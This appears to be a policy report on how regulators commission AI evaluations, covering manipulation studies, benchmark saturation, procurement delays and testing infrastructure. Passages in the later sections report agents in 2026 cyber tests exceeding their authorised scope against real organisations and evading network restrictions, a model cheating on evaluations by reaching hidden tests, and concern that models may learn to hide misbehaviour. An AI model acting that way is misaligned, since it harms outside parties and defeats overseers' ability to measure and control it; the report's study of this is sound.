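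So the rule probably did not create the two best-known tests, though the broader campaign may have sped up their publication. A better sign of influence would be a vendor adding such a test after the rule when it had none before. Grok is the obvious place to look, and Hickok found that the model card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". She wrote only two weeks after the agencies' deadline, which may have been too soon to see a change.

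### Manipulation and the EU's code

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the GPAI Code of Practice that covers large-scale risks. It is dated 10 July 2025 and names four risks, including harmful manipulation. On 22 September, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework as a "critical capability level", a point at which the company thinks a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections. The Commission lists Google as a signatory of the code, so Google had promised to assess this risk.

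Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates the framework's two earlier versions to May 2024 and February 2025. METR's August 2024 examples of common thresholds in company policies did not include manipulation either. Here the timing and the name are both consistent with the Code's influence, and the change is to a formal commitment of the kind the Code was meant to produce. Google attributed the new version to work with outside experts, lessons from using the earlier versions and evolving practice in the field.

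The timing makes it less likely that the final Code prompted the test itself. On the day of the announcement, a Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had already developed a new suite of manipulation evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Ten weeks is a short time to design experiments on people, get ethical approval and recruit volunteers, so the work had probably begun before the Code was final.

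*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, on decisions about public policy, finance and health. Each participant rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive or make things up. Participants then rated the topic again and chose whether to act on their view, including with money.

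The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it could change what people believed and did. But how often it used these techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, and results differed between subjects and between countries. A regulator who counted manipulative phrases in a model's answers would therefore learn little about how much the answers changed people's decisions.

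Akbulut and colleagues cite the Code, but their definition comes from a classification of manipulation that some of them published in 2024. They read the AI Act and the Code as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They deliberately depart from this by also counting attempts to bypass someone's reasoning, even failed ones, partly because a developer can observe attempts before release.

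The choice of countries also suggests that the company did not build the test mainly to satisfy the AI Office. None of the three is in the EU, and a company with that aim would probably have included at least one member state. It may have chosen them for a simpler reason, such as the ease of recruiting English speakers. The study warns that findings from one region may not hold in another, so the AI Office cannot assume that the results apply to voters in Poland or patients in Spain.

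Research on persuasion was also growing independently of the Code. Akbulut and colleagues list recent experiments on how well AI systems persuade voters, and note that several developers had already mentioned manipulation or related risks in public documents. The Code's drafters read much of the same research. Its title page lists academics and policy researchers among the chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups, including Anka Reuel, who worked on three of the studies of gaps in published evaluations. Google and the drafters could both have taken the term "harmful manipulation" from a common source.

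Other companies' frameworks offer little evidence on this question so far. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) compared company policies with the Code. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies it used dated from April and May 2025, before the Code was final. Meta's was dated four days after the Code, too soon to show a response. Earlier drafts could still have influenced these policies, since companies could read them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* had compared company practice with the third draft.

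The next changes to these policies will allow a fairer comparison. The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as signatories, but not Meta. If the signatories all adopt thresholds for manipulation and Meta does not, the Code becomes a more convincing explanation. If Meta adopts one too, shared concern about the risk looks more likely.

So far, the evidence supports at most the claim that the Code helped turn an existing line of research at Google into a formal commitment. That commitment is tentative. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still called the manipulation level "exploratory", though it kept the level in the version of the framework it published in April.

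### Fields with longer records

Requests for AI evaluations are only a few years old. Nuclear regulation, government research and medicine have tried similar arrangements for longer.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has had its own research office since the 1970s. When licensing staff need a technical answer, their office can send the research office a "user need request" that states the question and its regulatory purpose. The research office does the work itself or through national laboratories and contractors, and its reports often cite the request that prompted them.

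The AI cases lack this paper trail, which lets an outsider see who asked for a study, when they asked and what came back. The regulator that will use the answer also funds the study, so there is little doubt that the request led to it. The NRC also has an independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which regularly reviews its research. Expert review can show whether a study was sound and useful, but it's much harder to show what the NRC would have missed by asking the wrong question. The research office therefore also does some longer-term work that no licensing office has requested.

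British government departments publish the questions they want research to help answer in documents called Areas of Research Interest. For *How well do the UK government's 'areas of research interest' work as boundary objects to facilitate the use of research in policymaking?*, Boaz and Oliver (2023) interviewed 25 researchers, civil servants, funders and people who work between them. Readers sometimes needed help to work out what a department meant by a question. Boaz and Oliver concluded that the lists are useful but "no magic bullet", and that they give an incomplete picture of what government wants to know. Interviews like these can help explain how people use a list, but not how many studies exist because of it.

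Medicine has figures on a slightly different question. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition, usually a top ten. *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the treatments in these priorities with those in registered trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials.

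The figures measure how far apart the two agendas were, but we can't infer from them what the priority lists achieved. A trial can take years to plan and fund, so the lists could not have influenced many of these trials. The gap between 37% and 86% may also have nothing to do with the lists, since charities and public funders have always had more reason than drug companies to test physiotherapy or dietary advice.

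Some of this applies to AI. Commercial sponsors had little reason to follow a list that did not help them sell a product, and the same may be true of AI developers, who do much of the testing of their own models. A published list of questions from hospitals or schools would probably influence public funders first. The British experience suggests that somebody also has to explain the questions to researchers. AISI's research agenda partly avoided the need for this by describing particular studies.

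The nuclear model is the most convincing and the hardest to copy. The NRC decides on licences, can demand information from the companies it regulates, and employs its own researchers. The EU's AI Office has comparable legal powers over general-purpose models but buys most of its tests from contractors. AISI has its own researchers but lacks those powers. Either could adopt one easy part of the NRC's method by numbering each request and printing that number on any test built in response. Classified requests could appear as a number alone. Within a few years, outsiders could count how many requests had led to a test.

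### A simulated evaluation market

A real market can't be rerun to see what would have happened if a regulator had asked for something else. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, the media, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models play the developers, funders and regulator, prompted to act as strategy teams or investment committees. In other runs, those actors follow fixed rules. Customers and the media follow rules in every run.

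A run lasts 40 rounds, each representing about a month. Developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. The evaluator scores their models and publishes a leaderboard, and developers use the scores to update their guesses about what each benchmark rewards. Some models then cause incidents, which the media covers. Before the next round begins, customers switch products, the regulator may step in and funders move their money.

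Every model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and carrying out multi-step tasks. Benchmarks and groups of customers differ in how much weight they give each ability. The main measure is the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs are closest to what the benchmark measures. Developers who follow the leaderboard invest too much in abilities that raise benchmark scores, so scores can rise without customers being any more satisfied.

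The team used the simulation to ask whether evaluators should keep their tests private. When language models made the decisions, switching all 13 benchmarks from public to private shrank the gap on ten. In every run, it widened the gap on the other three, which were instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The cause is the content of the private questions. In the simulation, a private test does not give exactly the same weight to each ability as the public version. The change in a model's score is:

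**c** · (**w**ₚᵣᵢᵥₐₜₑ − **w**ₚᵤᵦₗᵢ꜀)

where **c** is the list of the model's abilities and each **w** is a list of weights. Suppose a clinical test gives a weight of 0.65 to knowledge and 0.35 to reasoning, and a model rates 0.4 for knowledge and 0.6 for reasoning. It scores 0.47. If the private version moves the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, the same model scores 0.49. (The abilities and the private weights are invented for illustration.) Doctors are no better served than before, but the score has gone up, because the private test leans towards what the developer had already built.

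Dave and colleagues say that the simulation produces hypotheses and "predicts no real market". They have good reasons to be cautious:

- They chose the abilities, the benchmark weights and the customers' needs themselves, and the gap is defined in terms of these choices.
- They assumed that private tests weight abilities differently from public ones. When they gave both versions the same weights, the stable pattern disappeared.
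- Which benchmarks get worse depends on the mix of tests. When the first set included a test of expert knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs with fixed rules.
- Among customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results reverse.
- The model leaves out the safety tests that developers run internally, and buyers who run their own trials.

When the fixed rules made the decisions, scoring alone accounted for 93–96% of the change in the gap, and the developers' responses for very little. The result therefore mostly follows from the scoring and is weak evidence about how companies behave. The AI Office could still use it by asking its contractors to show, before it relies on a private test, that the hidden questions require the same mix of skills as the risk scenario. If a private test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons rewards general reasoning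 more than laboratory knowledge, a high score may be weak evidence of danger.

Researchers could also use the simulation to study questions closer to a regulator's, such as whether audits make developers keep voluntary promises. Dave and colleagues describe how they would set up such a study but have not run it.

### What steering can cost

A request that does change the agenda may change it for the worse. For example, developers may train towards a test they know is coming. OpenAI says that it built its political-bias evaluation to "test and train" its models, and that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. This score alone doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a different test. OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias, but most conversations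 are not about politics, and the estimate relies on the same kind of grading.

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that other developers could repeat the test and improve on it. Publishing them also made the test as easy to train against as it is to check. An agency could reduce this problem by writing new prompt pairs for each purchase and keeping them private, while publishing the method. Two hundred pairs on topics from the agency's own work would also be more relevant than a general set.

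Narrow requests can also draw attention away from other subjects. Both political-bias tests concentrate on American politics, as the purchasing rule does. A model that treats Democrats and Republicans alike could still give worse answers about caste in India. If a company has a limited budget for bias tests and its largest buyers ask only about party politics, it has little commercial reason to check. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a related point about research in general, that Western work on fairness focuses on race and gender and that researchers from a few countries tend to overlook other countries' problems.

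Casper and colleagues mainly argue against people who want governments to wait for strong evidence before regulating AI. They say the available evidence is skewed because researchers study what they can measure. Training a model to stop making openly hostile remarks about a group is fairly easy, and so is testing whether the training worked. Subtler bias in how the model describes people persists, and fewer tests detect it. Casper and colleagues also cite a review of benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness, which found that many mostly reflected a model's general ability. Companies may also keep what they learn to themselves. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

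Regulators who ask for measurable thresholds could make this bias worse. A threshold needs a number, so an official may choose a harm that already has one. This risk is greatest for harms without precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that this record helped lull engineers into ignoring warnings. Evidence from past performance alone would have been reassuring.

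They propose requiring information before demanding proof. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with a system, from process regulation, which governs how developers work. They argue that uncertainty is a reason to hurry with rules that produce evidence, even if it may also be a reason to delay a ban. They list 15 such rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a system after release, and protection for whistleblowers. None of these requires officials to guess the right danger in advance. By their count, the UK had adopted only one of the 15 as of February 2025, the institute that is now AISI.

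Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the measures are a burden, and they reply that leading developers had already promised to do the most demanding ones. The second is that disclosure would lead to heavier regulation. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence ought to influence policy in this way.

The first reply is weaker for smaller companies, which made no such promises. Broad disclosure also gives busy officials more to read, and a regulator could receive hundreds of pages about every model without learning what it needs to make a decision. A regulator will probably want both process rules, which are better at revealing dangers nobody thought to ask about, and specific requests, which are better at settling a decision.

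Google's experiments also suggest that requests need not favour easy measurements, since testing for manipulation took thousands of volunteers. However much the Code influenced this work, it named a hard problem without fixing a method, and researchers were free to include outcomes and attempts that the Code's definition leaves out. If the Commission had instead demanded a score on an existing benchmark of deceptive answers, the test would have been easier to run, but the Commission would have learned much less.

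### The politics of asking

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay on why evaluations may lose political support, Leicht observes that the same donors fund prominent evaluation organisations and the policy groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations. Opponents can then say that the lobbyists are creating customers for their friends. He suggests that evaluators sell a technical service and that someone without a stake in the industry decide which tests to order. A regulator or a group of deployers with its own questions could fill that role.

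Leicht also thinks that the market rewards the wrong tests. A finding that a model *can* do something frightening attracts headlines, and it can help the developer, since a model capable of sophisticated attacks is an impressive product. A careful measure of how often the model misbehaves gets less attention, even though it may be more useful to someone deciding whether to use the model. Specific requests could correct this by creating an audience for such measurements, but an official who requests a capability test because it is dramatic would make the problem worse.

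Even a requested result may not resolve a disagreement if people interpret it differently. When a model schemes against its instructions in a test, worried readers take this as proof of a dangerous ability, while sceptics think the model did what the testers pushed it to do. Leicht doubts that the two sides could agree on a threshold for scheming. Debating the interpretation before running the test, as Gekker and colleagues recommend, would at least help.

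Finally, Leicht warns that if companies release models regardless of alarming evaluation results, the public will get used to ignoring such results, and sceptics can later point out that the previous alarm came to nothing. His essay treats o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, as current, and practice has changed in some respects since then. For example, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. But OpenAI was following its own rule, and Leicht's complaint was that no government required a model to pass a particular test before release.

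He proposes that evaluators end with a graded recommendation, from "don't release" to "release without limits", and state whether the result concerns the present model or the direction of progress. Evaluators may be reluctant to write a recommendation because it involves a judgement about acceptable risk that they weren't elected to make. A regulator could make that judgement instead by stating in its request what it will do after each possible result.

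## Why does fast AI development make requests go out of date, and what shortens the delay?

A regulator that states in advance what it will do after each possible result assumes that the result will still mean something when it arrives. Fast AI development can undermine this in four ways:

- The test saturates, so it can no longer rank the best models.
- The danger changes, so the test answers an old question.
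- The system changes after its release, so the result describes something people no longer use.
- Models recognise the test or cheat on it, so the score stops measuring what it used to.

A harder test fixes only saturation. The other three call for different repairs.

### Tests that run out of room

In March 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games for AI systems. The system gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. People can solve all the games, but the best score of any leading model at launch was 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Less than six months later, on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

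ARC-AGI-3 measures general problem-solving, not danger, but a model has also reached the top score on at least one security test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. On a harder test, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. A regulator that had asked for ExploitBench results could no longer tell from them whether Astra's successor was a better hacker, but ExploitGym results could still show this.

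METR's main test reached the limit of what it can measure even sooner. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On 8 May, 99 days later, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records both changes.

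A threshold can also go out of date while its test is still useful. Experts with PhDs scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models first beat the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts, or roughly 61%. The questions can still distinguish better models from worse ones, but a regulator that had asked to be told when a model matched a PhD-level biologist would now get the same answer about every leading model.

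### When the danger changes

On 28 July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Most of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier that month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a METR investigation published in August.

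AISI asked readers to treat its own incident with caution because its test design had partly enabled the behaviour, and misconfigurations had led some agents to conclude wrongly that the task had no proper solution. But in some runs the agent had everything it needed and still acted this way. AISI concluded that the risks had shifted, and that harm may now come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a developer's or tester's own systems, as well as from people who misuse a public model.

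A request written in 2025 might have asked only whether members of the public could misuse a released model. An evaluator could have answered it fully without learning anything about what happened in July. The most useful new question is whether an agent stays within its authorised scope when a task is hard or impossible. This question applies before release and needs a different test.

Even METR, an evaluator close to the subject, tested GPT-5.6 Sol more for capability than for behaviour. It explained in late June that it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. The July incidents were not catastrophic, so they don't refute that judgement, but they show that a less severe problem can become urgent within weeks.

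A developer can respond quickly to an incident. By 3 September, less than eight weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had built a new evaluation based on it. The evaluation gives a model a hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its intended scope. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. However, OpenAI had the agents' logs, which an outside evaluator would first have had to obtain.

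### The same model, a different system

Users can make a model more capable after its release, without changing the model itself, by adding better scaffolding. AISI compared the strongest models in basic scaffolding with the strongest models in the best scaffolding built by outsiders. On SWE-bench, a software engineering test, the better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. New models in basic scaffolding did not match the previous generation's best agents. AISI's latest tests suggested that the gap was closing, but it could not tell whether scaffolding now mattered less or whether scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum.

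Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large such differences can still be. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra decided which notes to carry forward and scored 62.7%. When ARC Prize let it use OpenAI's own features for keeping its earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations, it scored 99.9%. A regulator comparing developers needs the lower score, because every model took that test on equal terms, while one that wants to know what customers can do with the product needs the higher score.

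The product also changes. If a supplier releases better scaffolding in June, a test from March measured the old product, even if the supplier keeps the model's name and version number. This matters more for requests about long tasks with tools than for requests about knowledge, such as whether a model can explain a chemical process.

### Three readings for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) published in June, shows what happens when a model cheats. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In some tasks the model got at the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. The time horizon then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

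| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. If a regulator had set a threshold of 24 hours, perhaps to trigger stricter controls, the result would have depended on a scoring rule that the regulator had probably never thought about. Even the usual method gives an interval that includes 24 hours. Throwing out the suspicious attempts did not solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

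METR still said it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That judgement may well be right, but it came from the developer's evidence and not from the test METR had set out to run.

GPT-5.6 Sol also showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because more worrying tendencies would probably have been visible too. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether a model is doing this, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A regulator would therefore have to ask for that access as well as a pre-release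 test.

### What 281 days can cost

The AI Office announced its €9 million tender on 28 April 2025. SecureBio, a member of the group that won the CBRN lot, announced the award on 3 February 2026, 281 days later. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *T* days, then over a delay of *d* days it grows by a factor of:

2^(*d*/*T*)

Published estimates of *T* differ. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, found that they had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. METR's January 2026 update gave 89 days for the period since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. The table applies all three estimates to the EU tender and three other periods.

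| Period | Length | Doubling every 207 days | Every four months (122 days) | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's work to build the Zero Energy network | 5 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |
| EU tender, from announcement to award | 281 days | 2.6 times | 4.9 times | 9 times |
| US chemistry benchmark, from agreement to publication | About 20 months | 8 times | 32 times | More than 100 times |
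| The whole EU contract for CBRN | 3 years | 39 times | About 500 times | About 5,000 times |

The last row mainly shows that nobody can plan three years ahead by extrapolating a trend. If models could complete one-hour tasks at the start of the contract, by the end they would complete tasks of about 500 hours under the middle estimate and 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, under the fastest. The EU's contractors will have to replace tests during the contract whichever estimate is closest.

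Even the second row is only a rough guide for the tests the AI Office commissioned. METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and don't measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or manipulate voters. Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. They are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model has to operate a computer by sight, according to a January 2026 note by METR. A rise in task length also doesn't imply an equal rise in danger, because an attacker's main obstacle may be access to a laboratory.

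The estimates are uncertain partly because METR's figures for how long its tasks take humans are noisy. In March 2026, METR thought that correcting for this might lower the newest models' time horizons by around 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. METR also corrected a separate mistake in its calculations that month, after it had published the 89-day figure.

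How much a delay matters depends on how hard the test is. METR's method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If the tasks in a new test take people a few times longer than models can manage when the request goes out, a ninefold rise in the length models can manage could saturate the test before anyone runs it. Tasks a thousand times too long would still be too hard. The EU's contractors also write their tests after the award, so they can design them for the models of 2026. The 281 days therefore did more to delay the start of the work than to make its content out of date. The full delay will be longer, because the 281 days run only to the award, not to the first result.

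A slow request can still produce a usable test, as the chemistry benchmark DualChem shows. In February 2025 the US centre now called CAISSI announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems, and the government chose chemistry as a first subject. The partnership's benchmark came out in late October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes, such as how to make a protein.

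Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were generally 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, so the test was not close to saturated when it appeared. Models also answered most questions they had flagged as possibly dangerous, which older benchmarks would not have revealed because they asked openly for harmful help. These figures are Scale's own. Building the test accounts for only part of the 20-month delay, because the partners also spent time deciding what to measure.

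### Standards that came after their deadline

The EU has had a longer delay with its technical standards for high-risk AI. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026. By then, one standard had been published, on quality management. It became applicable on 14 October, more than three years after the request, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

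The remaining standards matter more for product testing because they cover subjects such as bias and data quality. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were still out for public comment in July 2026, and those on bias and data quality were due out for comment in September.

AI progress only partly explains the delay. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, also pointed to the size and variety of the committee, which has to reach consensus, and to legal requirements that had no established testing practice for the committee to write down.

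In October 2025 the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, tried to speed up their work. They asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the public consultation went well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments on a standard that skips the vote go into its next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. The bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026, but by January several standards were not expected until April 2027 and the Commission was drafting fallback guidelines, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

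Lawmakers responded by postponing the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and education now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the delayed standards as one reason. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates do not depend on the standards being ready. If the standards are delayed again, companies will have to show compliance without them.

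The postponement gives a hospital or employer more time to prepare, but it also removes a reason for suppliers to pay for tests now. A deployer that needs evidence about bias before December 2027 will have to ask for it in a contract. The delay probably harms the content of these standards less than it would harm a test of hacking skill, because models can reach the top score on such a test, which cannot happen with rules on documenting data or organising checks.

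### When the tests themselves became the danger

The incidents of July 2026 interrupted some of the testing that regulators rely on. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. In September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The pause was either temporary or had exceptions, because AISI later reported tests of a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra.

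These interruptions affected the kind of test that had become most informative. A developer can run a list of written questions at any time because doing so cannot cause an attack, but a test of whether an agent can break into a network has to give the agent tools and somewhere to use them. A regulator with a question about hacking could therefore have had to wait just when the question became most urgent.

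The incidents also produced faster rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models weeks after the breaches. AISI plans to monitor its tests while they run, which it says would have revealed the July behaviour sooner. Both this monitoring and the containment checks in the voluntary American practices of October add staff time to a test. A request for an agent test should now include money for containment and live monitoring, and allow for a restart if something goes wrong.

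### Ordering before the question is known

A framework contract fixes suppliers, prices and terms in advance, so that a public body can order particular jobs later without a new competition. The on-request work in the EU tender operates largely this way. If the AI Office can order a new test from its existing contractors within, say, 60 days, models would improve about 1.4 times during the wait, compared with 4.9 times during a fresh tender, assuming their capabilities double every four months. The office has started such contracts but has not said how quickly an order produces a result.

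In February 2026 NIST sought something similar for computing. According to Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, it wanted companies that could quickly host newly released models with published weights so that its testing centre could examine them. NIST expected to ask for bids and possibly award a contract by its third fiscal quarter, which ends in June. Standing capacity costs money even when no important model appears. A framework also commits the buyer to suppliers it chose before it knew the danger, so a group picked for its knowledge of viruses may have to answer a question about runaway agents.

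A public body can shorten the delay further by writing requests that take effect when a model reaches a set level of capability. Developers already use such triggers in their own safety frameworks, and AISI used early results in its tiered pilot to decide whether to run deeper tests. Regulators could order tests the same way, though none has yet published such an arrangement.

The trigger for a request has to come early enough to leave time to build the test. Zero Energy took five months to build. If a regulator wants a test of that size ready when models can complete 40-hour tasks, and the doubling time is four months, it has to make the request when models can complete tasks of about 17 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days, it has to make the request at about 12 hours. The 17-hour figure is already beyond the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable, and GPT-5.6 Sol's readings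 were 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours, so a single trigger could easily fire too late or too soon. A regulator would do better to accept any of several signals, such as a time horizon, a result from a simulated network or an incident report.

### Making a test last longer

Evaluators can leave room for models to improve on a test by including tasks that no current model can do, or by building a test whose difficulty they can raise. METR tried the first approach when it added long tasks in January, but 99 days later it posted its warning. ARC Prize releases a new generation of its test when models catch up, and is already exploring what should follow ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators could also add defences to a simulated network over time. AISI, for example, could add the human defenders that Zero Energy lacked.

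Harder tasks cost more because someone has to measure how hard they are for people. METR hires experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks. For some, it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before it launched ARC-AGI-3 and paid each $115 for a 90-minute session. Getting baselines from several experts on a month-long task takes a large budget and at least a month. Changing the tasks also makes old and new scores harder to compare, so METR had to recalculate the time horizons of earlier models when it expanded its collection.

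Keeping test questions private doesn't prevent a benchmark from saturating. ARC Prize reports top scores only on question sets that are wholly or partly private (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Astra still scored 99.9% on a partly private set.

NIST has begun to offer held-out testing to companies and researchers through a closed testbed, which it describes in its road map for the AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026). A data provider supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else can see, and receives measurements of how leading models perform. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

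NIST's testbed could become a useful channel for deployers. A group of hospitals could supply anonymised records and a task, such as spotting a missing referral, without publishing either. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests and handle sensitive but unclassified government data, but the testbed started in July 2026 with only three tests and results from one model. The first tasks all involve analysing images, for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, so none is a safety evaluation in the sense used here.

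Access will be limited for some time. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers by how easy their test is to add and how much impact it could have. It tests models in the order they arrive, so a regulator with an urgent question gets no priority. Data owners must also trust NIST with their records, though ExecutiveGov reports that the US centre has worked with OpenMined on ways to test models when the parties cannot share their data, models or questions.

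### Faster building and running

AISI published its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. It runs multi-step tests, scores them and keeps detailed logs. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Inspect has the longest record of use of the remedies here. Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial, partly because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and other government bodies use it too, according to AISI. AISI later released an Engineering Playbook explaining the rest of its system, including how it isolates dangerous tests and runs very large models.

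Shared software shortens only part of the work. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because systems break, tasks need repairs, and several people have to check runs in which the model may have cheated. Better software can reduce the breakdowns, but people would still have to write the risk model and decide whether an odd result is a cheat. Better software would not have shortened the EU tender either. And if many evaluators rely on one program, a mistake in it could affect all their results.

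Language models could help with the slower steps. Evaluators already use them for marking, and METR also uses them to flag runs that look like cheating before people review them. There is much less evidence for letting models write the tests. A model can draft thousands of questions in an afternoon, but experts must still decide which ones are correct and relevant. Experts selected DualChem's 600 questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. If each review took 15 minutes, one reviewer would need 150 hours, even if a model had written the questions.

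An AI-written test may also share blind spots with the model it tests, especially if one company made both. The safest way to use AI is probably to write new versions of questions that experts have already approved, which would make it harder for a model to rely on answers it has seen. Those versions would not be independent cases, so they cannot replace new questions from people who know the work.

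### Putting a date on the answer

An expiry date stops people from relying on an old evaluation, though it does not make evaluation faster. It also takes almost no effort to write. METR has come close to setting one by publishing the point beyond which its measurements are unreliable.

The regulator can work out when to review a general rule about new models. Suppose it decides that ordinary controls are enough for models with a time horizon below eight hours, and the best current model has a horizon of two hours. The best model will reach the limit after two doublings, which will take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every 207 days, eight months if it doubles every four months, or six months if it doubles every 89 days. A cautious regulator would review the rule after six months, since reviewing it too early does much less harm than reviewing it too late.

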